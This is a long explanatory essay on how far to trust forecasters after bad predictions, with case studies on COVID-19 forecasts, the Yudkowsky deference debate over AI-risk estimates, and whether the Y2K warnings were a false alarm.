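The chance that his next 95% claim about an epidemic is right falls 10.5 percentage points, the same drop as for the stranger. For a 95% claim about law, such as how a court will rule, the chance falls only 3.5 points, from 92.5% to 89%. The drop for law is a third as large because a third of the reader's initial doubt was about a general fault. If the reader raised that share to two-thirds because of Tetlock's results, the drop for law would be 7 points.

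A good record in law changes this a great deal. Suppose the professor has also made 40 unrelated legal predictions at 95% and got 38 right. That nearly rules out a general fault as serious as the one in the model, so the miss on the epidemic barely lowers confidence in his legal predictions. It still lowers confidence in his next claim about epidemics by about 10 points, from 89% to 79%. His record in law had raised that confidence by only two points before the miss.

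The same reasoning applies to the epidemiologist, except that the fields are closer together. An error counts against other claims to the extent that they depend on whatever went wrong. John Ioannidis's figure of 10,000 US deaths was wrong mainly about the share of people infected. If we treat it as a forecast, it counts heavily against his judgement of how far an epidemic will spread, but only slightly against his ability to estimate a death rate from limited data.

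### Signs of a general fault

How a forecaster responds to a miss can reveal more about the general part than the miss does. Suppose that after a clear miss, people with a general fault refuse to revise their views 60% of the time, and everyone else refuses 20% of the time. The table continues the example of the law professor with no known record.

| What the reader knows | Chance of a general fault | Next "95%" on epidemics | Next "95%" on law |
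|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| He missed | 24% | 77% | 89% |
| He missed and refused to revise | 49% | 75% | 83% |
| He missed and revised | 14% | 78% | 92% |

His refusal to revise damages his standing in law more than the wrong prediction did. Revising restores most of that lost standing but does little for his standing on epidemics, because admitting an error doesn't add to his knowledge of epidemiology. Levy and Savulescu list admitting past errors among the signs of a trustworthy expert.

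Extreme certainty also suggests a general fault, but it is weaker evidence of one when the forecast was outside the forecaster's own field. According to Ballantyne, ignorance of a subject can itself produce confidence, so a forecaster may be certain about viruses but suitably cautious in their own field. Ignorance is less of an excuse once specialists have explained the problem. Someone who then ignores them, or accuses them of fraud as Pauling did, shows a habit that could do harm in any subject.

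Epstein's refusal to give up his theory is therefore more worrying for his legal work than his forecast of 500 deaths. His argument about who had really died of COVID-19 is also more worrying, because causation is part of his own field. Most of his legal views aren't forecasts, though, and judges and opposing lawyers may catch the kind of mistakes that nobody checked for in his article on the virus. Readers have some reason to look more carefully at his legal arguments, but not to dismiss them.

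General faults can make people too cautious as well. On 9 March, one of Aaronson's readers calculated that if everyone in the United States caught the virus and 1% died, there would be about 3 million deaths. That sounded crazy, so the reader divided by 100 and told friends to expect 30,000. The reader knew enough about epidemics to see the danger but was reluctant to believe a shocking result, and that reluctance could spoil a forecast about any subject. Aaronson blamed his own slowness on a fear of embarrassment, and suggested that people shouldn't rely on him for early warnings of any catastrophe.

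### From the near future to the distant future

Even within one subject, a forecaster can move into unfamiliar territory by looking further ahead. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it remains an open problem how to extend track records from questions that resolve fairly soon to much longer horizons.

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity provides some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the organisers' first check of the tournament's short-run forecasts, published in September 2025. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

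Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the third percentile among the participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited those rules.

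The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use these accuracy scores to decide whether the optimists or the pessimists deserve more trust about the rest of the century.

That doesn't prove that skill disappears over long horizons. The institute compared accuracy with people's beliefs about long-run risks, and nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right. A small set of questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes real correlations look weaker. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true skill, a correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as only 0.1. With 169 participants, that would be hard to tell from zero.

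Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
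| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' view by about 65 to 1. But they probably share a cause, which is that language models in general improved faster than expected. If we count them as one surprise, the ratio is about 3 to 1. This is a reason to give the specialists more weight on the next question about AI progress, though they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

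The specialists' lead didn't extend to climate technology, where they were more optimistic than the superforecasters and did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would explain why the specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology.

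The errors on AI are relevant to some long-run estimates. A superforecaster who thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly now has less reason to think so. One who expected capable AI to remain under human control has learned much less, because a mathematics score doesn't measure whether people can control AI.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

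## Set the weight for the forecaster's later views

A reader who has decided how far to trust a forecaster still has to choose how to use that person's next prediction. The reader can give it less weight, but sometimes another approach is better: correcting the stated probabilities and otherwise listening as before, using the person's ideas but not their numbers, or judging the arguments regardless of who makes them.

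### Lower the weight or correct the numbers

Recalibration helps only if the forecasts contain some information. Suppose Anna and Carl each give a 90% chance to half the events on a long list and a 10% chance to the other half.

| | "90%" events that happen | "10%" events that happen | Brier score as stated | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
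| Carl | 50% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Anna's forecasts are useful if the reader treats her 90% as 70% and her 10% as 30%, because the events she calls likely do happen more often than those she calls unlikely. Without that adjustment, her score is no better than that of someone who answers 50% to everything, so a reader who looked only at scores would wrongly ignore her. No adjustment makes Carl's forecasts useful, so the reader should give them no weight.

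Recalibrating a forecaster reliably takes a long record and a consistent error. Scott Alexander was slightly underconfident in 2019 and overconfident in 2020, so a correction based on 2019 would have made his 2020 forecasts worse. After a single miss, a reader can't tell an Anna from a Carl, so the sensible response is to trim the stated confidence a little and give a little more weight to other people.

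Some forecasters notice useful things that others miss but make unreliable numerical predictions. Michael Levitt saw early on that China's epidemic was slowing, but his later forecasts for other countries were too low, by amounts that varied too widely for a simple correction to fix. A reader could have learned from him to watch the growth rate while ignoring his predicted totals.

Judging the arguments alone works best for readers who can check each step. A virologist didn't need Richard Epstein's track record to see what was wrong with his theory about deadly strains dying out. A lawyer reading Epstein's article probably found the theory plausible, and would have done better to ask what epidemiologists expected. Most people are in the lawyer's position on most subjects, so they need to defer somewhat, by moving their own estimate towards another person's because of who holds it.

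### Weighted averages

A reader who listens to several people can combine their probabilities in a weighted average:

combined probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is one forecaster's probability, each w is that forecaster's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose three forecasters give an event 90%, 40% and 20%. With equal weights, the combined probability is 50%. If the reader cuts the first forecaster's weight to 0.2 after a bad miss and gives the others 0.4 each, the combined probability falls to 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.42, or 42%.

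Roger Cooke designed the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. Besides the real questions, the organiser asks each expert perhaps 20 test questions from the same field, to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each one, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The method then calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. The result sets the expert's weight. Experts who fall below a cut-off get no weight.

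The calibration score falls steeply as misses increase. A calibrated expert should have about two of 20 answers fall outside their ranges. An expert with four outside, split evenly between too high and too low, scores 0.62, while one with eight scores 0.006. Doubling the misses therefore cuts the weight about a hundredfold, unless the second expert's ranges are far narrower.

The main criticism is that organisers have often judged the method by the same test questions they used to set the weights, which overstates its accuracy. In a fair trial, they set the weights on some questions and score the combined forecast on others, and its advantage over a simple average is then smaller. Test scores may also be a poor guide to how well an expert will answer the real question. An expert who knows the death tolls of past influenza seasons may do well on a test about them and still misjudge a new coronavirus.

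Cooke's shuffling experiment showed that some experts are consistently better than others. But weights based on a few weeks of results made no significant difference to McAndrew and Reich's pool, so equal weights are reasonable when records are short. With long records, an organiser can keep only the best forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones.

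### How long it takes to recognise skill

Weights based on performance need enough questions to separate skill from luck. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores 0.25. Another forecaster is always ten percentage points off and scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for an average of 0.26. The average gap is only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the second forecaster's score up or down by 0.1 each time.

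| Questions | Expected gap in total score | Typical effect of luck | Chance that the worse forecaster wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 2 | 2% |

The last two chances come from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) and are for a forecaster who is 10% off. They apply to a contest between two people, and luck matters more in a large tournament.

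Philip Tetlock's project identified its superforecasters by ranking thousands of people after seasons of about nine months and more than 100 questions, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend the same approach to anyone who is able to use it. Few readers are, and some questions will not resolve for years.

Researchers have therefore looked for faster ways to identify skilled forecasters. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2025) conclude that, as their title states, *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87.

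Another shortcut is to score people against the crowd's average forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The reasoning is that the average is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts in it (Himmelstein, 2021). But this penalises someone who is right when the crowd is wrong. In February 2020, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases. Someone who gave 30% would have looked like the worse forecaster until cases passed that number, when their Brier score would have been 0.49 against the superforecasters' 0.94. The method may work well over many ordinary questions, but it is a bad way to judge people who warn of something unusual.

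Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, closeness to the crowd's forecasts, behaviour such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise, including qualifications and media appearances. The evidence for this order comes mostly from tournaments on world events. Readers usually know more about a public figure's qualifications and media appearances than about their past accuracy.

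Even a published track record can mislead if the forecaster or an admirer did the grading. Admirers of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil often repeat that 86% of his predictions came true. The programmer Dan Luu graded the list behind that figure and got 7%. The result depends heavily on how generously the grader treats vague wording, so readers should look at some of the predictions before using either number to set a weight. Luu also gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan mostly made very cautious predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. A high hit rate shows that someone is careful about what they predict, but it may be little evidence of how well they would do on a hard question.

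### The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

The fullest public argument about how much weight to give someone's views after bad predictions concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022 he was writing as if this was nearly certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people were becoming frightened because it was Yudkowsky saying it. One of Yudkowsky's essays that year caused a great stir although, in Garfinkel's view, it contained no substantial new arguments.

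In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He based this on a series of Yudkowsky's old predictions. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he took the risk seriously himself, putting it at a low to middle single-digit percentage this century.

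In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to create a program that would improve itself and transform the world very quickly. Garfinkel added that in the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, based on arguments that still had large gaps.

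Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. That defence is fair for a limited purpose, because a few large misses can refute the claim that someone has an exceptional record, even if a critic went looking for them. But they can't show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than his colleagues, because Garfinkel didn't search the colleagues' old writings in the same way. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about how much people should defer.

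Some of the misses also look smaller in the original wording. "My own guess" suggests a probability above 50%, not near-certainty. The prediction of disaster depended on nanotechnology arriving, so only the date has turned out wrong. And Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky thought the economy could plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but the passage he quotes in a footnote shows that Hanson brought up that number and that Yudkowsky said it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end of the process.

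Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that people who open up a new subject make big claims, some of which will be wrong, and that cautious researchers may have cleaner records only because they never made claims bold enough to be proved wrong. He would rather correct Yudkowsky's probabilities and then give the corrected view a good deal of weight.

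Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question. Yudkowsky may be an unusually original thinker, but that doesn't make his probabilities more accurate than other people's. By 2022 their community already took AI risk seriously, and it needed to know whether the risk was closer to 5% or 99%. Ngo then worked through an example.

### Ngo's numbers and Shah's objection

The case was whether to fund an organisation to improve Yudkowsky's health, so that he could do more work. Ngo reasoned that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true. He supposed that Yudkowsky gives them 90% and that he and everyone else in the field give them 10%. He then halved the 90% to correct for overconfidence and gave the result a weight of 30%:

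0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 20.5%

Someone who ignored Yudkowsky would say 10%, so listening to him roughly doubles the estimate. Ngo considered that a small difference, since estimates of what a grant will achieve are often wrong by more than a factor of two.

Halving a probability is a crude correction because it turns 90% into 45% and 10% into 5%, so a claim and its denial would add up to only 50%. Shrinking the odds is more consistent. For example, taking the square root turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%. The table shows the combined estimate for each method and several weights.

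| Weight on Yudkowsky | 90% as stated | 90% read as 75% | 90% read as 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 27.5% |

Ngo's method gives 20.5%. Leaving the 90% alone and cutting the weight to 10%, which is closer to what Garfinkel wanted, gives 18%. The two methods can therefore produce almost the same number on a single question. The bigger difference is that a reader who gives Yudkowsky a weight of 30% will spend more time on his arguments than one who gives him 10%.

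Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, objected that people defer to others on which actions are worthwhile as well as on probabilities, and that estimates of how worthwhile an action is can differ by orders of magnitude. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If so, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, it matters in one future in two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, which would make the difference tenfold.

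Shah compared deferring completely to Yudkowsky with not deferring at all. A weighted average makes the difference much smaller in this example. If a reader starts with a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe and gives the 99.99% estimate a weight of 30%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 50% to 35%, and the pandemic work loses about 30% of its value.

Very large estimates are different because one person's estimate can decide the result even at a low weight. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks one project is 1,000 times as valuable as another, and everyone else thinks they are equal. With a weight of 30% on his view, the average is about 300 times. Cutting the weight to 10% still leaves it at about 100. Shah was right that averages can go badly wrong here, and halving the estimate would hardly help.

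Ngo proposed dividing resources among outlooks instead of averaging their estimates. A funder who gives Yudkowsky's outlook 10% weight would spend 10% of the money as that outlook recommends. This limits the damage an extreme estimate can do, and it keeps connected beliefs together. A funder who moved money into AI because Yudkowsky thinks the danger is overwhelming, while ignoring his doubts that more money would help, would not be following his view or anyone else's. Shah thought this method was reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter, since lowering one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

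### What later events have shown

Some of the predictions in this dispute now have answers.

| Yudkowsky's prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
| His institute builds an AI that surpasses humans by 2020 | Wrong |
| A small team makes the breakthrough with little computing power | Progress has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data |
| AI has little effect on the world before a sudden jump | It became a huge industry first; a jump could still come |
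| AI will very probably kill everyone | Not resolved |

The evidence on computing power has become stronger since Garfinkel wrote. Dylan Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that spending on AI infrastructure was on course for $650–700 billion in 2026. Hanson was closer to the truth when he argued in 2008 that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI by writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

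These outcomes are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's views on how AI will be built and how suddenly it will improve. They affect his estimate of the danger only as far as it depends on those views. A sudden jump was central to his early arguments, so the estimate he held then has lost some of its support. Later arguments that don't need a jump should be judged separately. But his broadest claim, that AI would become powerful enough to deserve serious attention, has held up very well.

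### Keeping unreliable thinkers for their ideas

Scott Alexander argues in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) that one brilliant idea should be enough to make someone worth reading, even if they are often wrong, and that one terrible idea should not rule them out. He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses on demand. Half are false and the rest are as important as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and he thinks it would probably remain so if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true, because scientists could test them and discard the false ones. Isaac Newton worked out gravity and also spent years looking for codes in the Bible, and Alexander suspects that the same sensitivity to patterns led to both.

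Alexander's argument depends on ideas being easy to test. Physicists could check the theory of gravity and ignore the Bible codes, but nobody can test a forecast of an epidemic's death toll until people have died. Readers of Epstein's article had to decide what they thought of the restrictions before the count could prove him wrong. Alexander himself accepts that a thinker's ninety-nine stupid ideas make it more likely that the hundredth has a hidden flaw, and that people who don't trust themselves to spot errors should read someone more conventional.

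One commenter regretted using the same reasoning to recommend to newcomers a man who had original ideas but whose arguments had drawn complaints. The commenter concluded that a community needs to know whose conclusions it can build on, and that a manipulative person can mislead people for years before they notice. The commenter later said they would no longer put it the same way. Alexander mostly agreed, saying that he had been thinking of books and that people are worse at filtering out bad ideas when they meet someone charismatic.

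The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives a different reason for patience in *Epistemic Tenure*. He imagines that Bob, who earned respect by being right before others or by inventing useful ideas, now says something obviously wrong. Garrabrant would keep giving Bob attention even if he was confident Bob was mistaken. If Bob expects to lose his standing over one bad idea, he may stop having risky ideas, including good ones, and neither he nor anyone else would notice the loss.

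Garrabrant was unsure how far he believed this, and his evidence was slight. He had noticed that it was harder to start writing posts he expected people to dislike, even when he thought they were worth publishing. Attention is also limited, so Bob's bad idea would take time away from someone else's good one. Commenters raised other problems. Many people have only one great idea, and tenure would bring their other work attention it doesn't deserve. One commenter thought Bob should simply develop courage. Another thought that an obviously wrong belief, held for obviously wrong reasons, should count against Bob's reputation, but only as one part of his whole record.

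The most useful comment on *Epistemic Tenure* distinguishes good sources of hypotheses from good sources of conclusions. When a good source of hypotheses insists that something is true, it is worth thinking about, while a busy reader can act as if a good source of conclusions is right. Mistaking someone for the first wastes some reading time, but mistaking them for the second can lead to a bad decision, so a person who has made a confident wrong prediction can keep the first role on much weaker evidence than the second. This distinction also fits the dispute over Yudkowsky, since Ngo was mostly defending him as a good source of hypotheses and Garfinkel was mostly denying that he was a good source of conclusions.

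### More weight for people who were right early

Readers also have to decide how much more weight to give someone they dismissed who turns out to be right. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to an effective altruism conference and found it dominated by talk of AI. He wrote an article worrying that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. He now says he was plainly wrong, and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI then "much, much more".

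He has some recent forecasts to support this. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of that community, made predictions about AI in 2025 that Matthews describes as very accurate. Their main error was expecting AI companies to earn much less than they did. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts many people thought were wildly fast, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Actual investment was on course to be 25% to 35% higher.

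Matthews also found specific faults in his old reasoning. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he had a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. He can correct both habits, however much weight he gives to other people's views.

His argument for trusting the whole community is weaker. The people he remembers from 2015 include several who became prominent because AI took off, and he was bound to think of them first. Their successes also share a cause, the rapid progress of AI. Yudkowsky belongs to the community too, so a fair record would include his predictions about nanotechnology. Matthews, who now works for a large funder of AI safety research, does acknowledge that the community disagrees a great deal about the dangers.

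The year-ahead predictions are better evidence than the 2015 bet because they were specific and other people can check them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to the people who do well. For now, the record justifies giving Cotra and Wildeford extra weight on what AI will be able to do next year, but much less on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, where nobody has a track record.

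Matthews applies the extra weight with some restraint. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and he doesn't consider that the most likely outcome. In 2015 he would have dismissed such a forecast outright, but now he listens to the case for it.

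## Check whether a failed warning was a false alarm: Y2K and acid rain

Whether readers should lose trust in someone who warned of a catastrophe that never came depends on why it never came. The warning may have been a false alarm, meaning the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, or people may have acted on the warning and averted the harm. The harm can also arrive in a milder form than predicted, which makes the warning partly right.

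False alarms and averted harms look alike afterwards, because little happens in either case. The better preparation works, the more it seems to have been a waste of money, which is known as the preparedness paradox. It also lets bad forecasters off too easily, since they can always claim that their warning prevented the harm.

Suppose a serious computer fault would cripple 90% of the organisations that ignore it and 5% of those that prepare, while a harmless one would cripple none. If a prepared organisation comes through unharmed, the odds that the fault was harmless are multiplied by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If an unprepared one comes through unharmed, they are multiplied by 1/0.10, or 10. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from places that did little to prepare, if there are any.

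### The Y2K fault

Many twentieth-century programs stored years as two digits. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of a program that calculates the age of someone born in 1950. In 1999 it subtracts 50 from 99 and gets 49, but in 2000 it subtracts 50 from 0 and gets −50. Some programs would keep running despite the error, some would store the wrong age and corrupt other records, and some would stop. It was very hard to predict how a given program would behave.

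Programmers in the 1960s left the century out of dates to save expensive storage, and American data standards then made six-digit dates normal. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged caution about the practice in 1971 and warned in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes related faults: some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980, some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file, and others did not recognise 2000 as a leap year.

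Date faults had already caused trouble by then. In 1992 a woman of 104 received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds, because she was born in "88". A leap-year fault did more harm on 31 December 1996, when control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of days so far that year from 366 and could not handle the result, zero. The plant shut down, and some equipment was damaged. Staff at a sister plant with the same software heard about it in time and overrode the system by hand.

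### What forecasters expected

The most extreme forecasts were of social collapse. Ed Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted in March 1998 that a dozen American cities would resemble Beirut and that the US government "will fail on 1/1/2000. Period." The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes him, notes that Yourdon softened this in October 1999. The economist Ed Yardeni warned of a recession that might be as severe as the one after the 1970s oil shock, but American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug* also reports him saying it was not inevitable.

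Many engineers were less certain. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reports the probabilities he gave colleagues at Cambridge University in July 1998. He thought these estimates were fairly typical of engineers working on the problem.

| Outcome for Britain | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours | 5% |
| Lesser disruption, such as failures of some local utilities | 15% |
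| Indirect disruption from business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

The last outcome is roughly what happened, which gives Anderson a log score of 1.6. Yourdon's "Period" implied zero probability for any other outcome, so his score is infinite.

Anderson then examined the systems at Cambridge, which had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges that treated patients, ran particle accelerators, flew survey aircraft and housed students. Staff listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers. By December 1999 they had found no fault that would have seriously affected the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored it until January. In 1996 Anderson had bought a secluded house with a well, partly in case Y2K led to unrest. Three weeks before the new year, the well was broken and he wasn't sure he would bother to fix it.

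Official forecasts had become calmer too. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body funded by the World Bank, had been predicting few serious disruptions since September 1999. Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited* quotes an analyst who called it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready after being far behind six months earlier. The Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

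### What people spent and what failed

The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Thomas puts the world total at $300–500 billion but says the evidence for it is poor.

When the date came, there were hundreds of reported failures, nearly all of them small. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, a Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for a film recorded as 100 years overdue. Some nuclear power stations had faults in monitoring and other non-safety systems. No country lost its power grid, banks or telephone network.

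In the worst case Thomas describes, software in nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. The problem came to light only months later, when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusually high number of babies had the condition.

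Some Y2K failures came from the repairs. A botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and a telephone company had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory after updating its software.

The true number of failures was certainly higher than reported. The Senate committee noted that companies had no reason to publicise their mistakes, and that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found many. In a letter to Scientific American (*The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*), an engineer at a large money manager described sporadic minor failures that began days before the new year, after 20 months of repair work. But under-reporting could only have hidden small problems, because nobody could have concealed something as large as a national power cut.

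The forecasts were most wrong about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests at the end of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. Thomas cites an estimate of 7 billion embedded systems in the world in 1996, so the forecast rate implies 140–210 million failures and the revised rate about 70,000. Nobody could have fixed a hundred million chips in a year, so repairs can't explain most of that difference, and nearly all of the chips never had a dangerous fault.

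### Countries and firms that did little

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and so did many schools and small firms in countries that took the problem seriously. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany. Yet all these places came through about as well as the United States and Australia.

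Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation, and left the rest to "fix on failure", which means correcting faults only once they appear. His best evidence comes from small firms. The US government's own Y2K council explained their lack of trouble by saying that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. As Quiggin observes, that amounts to saying that fix on failure worked.

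He also thinks the danger had visibly shrunk before 2000. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. No critical system was known to have failed that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate was reasonable but uncertain, because a quiet 1999 was good evidence against dozens of critical failures but not against one or two. If six independent critical failures were coming in 2000, Gartner's split implies about three in 1999, and the chance of seeing none would be 4%. If only two were coming, the chance would be 34%. Gartner also expected embedded chip failures to cluster around the new year, so fewer of them would have appeared earlier in 1999.

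One reply from engineers and officials to the comparison with Italy is that Italy did more than Quiggin suggests. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 spending per telephone line, a rough way of adjusting for how much technology a country has. The United States spent $195, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Because Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States, its good result is weaker evidence of what would have happened with no work at all. But the Cooperation Center's own index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the Center found no significant differences in how countries fared.

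Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Once a supplier had corrected its software, every customer could use the correction. Repairs that cost $1–2 per line of code in 1996 eventually cost a few cents because programmers had built good tools. Motorola's $225 million budget went partly to helping its Asian suppliers find faults and to overtime that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*. Some countries set their clocks back, which postponed the problem cheaply.

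Quiggin answers that if safety had depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, nobody could have relied on work done abroad. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and rely on that work too. Anderson's survey supports both sides. Some expensive equipment at Cambridge, including medical scanners, would have failed without the manufacturers' corrections. But the university's own checking achieved very little, and Anderson thought the university would not have been much worse off doing nothing. Somebody had to write the corrections, so not everyone could have waited, but most users could have.

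The argument that other countries had fewer computers is weaker. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, used it to explain why developing countries had few problems. It is probably right for the poorest countries, but it doesn't explain Italy's case, since Italy had computers everywhere. Quiggin adds that countries with older equipment should have had more trouble, because old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

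The faults that engineers found in testing are the best evidence that some of the danger was real. When Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks forward to the end of 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut itself down in a similar test. These examples show that the mechanism worked as described, but they don't show that fixing the faults prevented disasters. The reactor shut down, as it should when its computers fail, and Chrysler could have broken the locks. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. About three of those (4%) had a fault, and any of the three could have forced Kraft to stop a production line.

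Fix on failure works when a failure is obvious, like a cash register that won't open. It didn't work for the Down's syndrome tests because the hospital software went on producing plausible results, so nobody knew there was anything to fix until the harm was done. Systems that could fail unnoticed deserved careful checking even if a failure would not have threatened the country.

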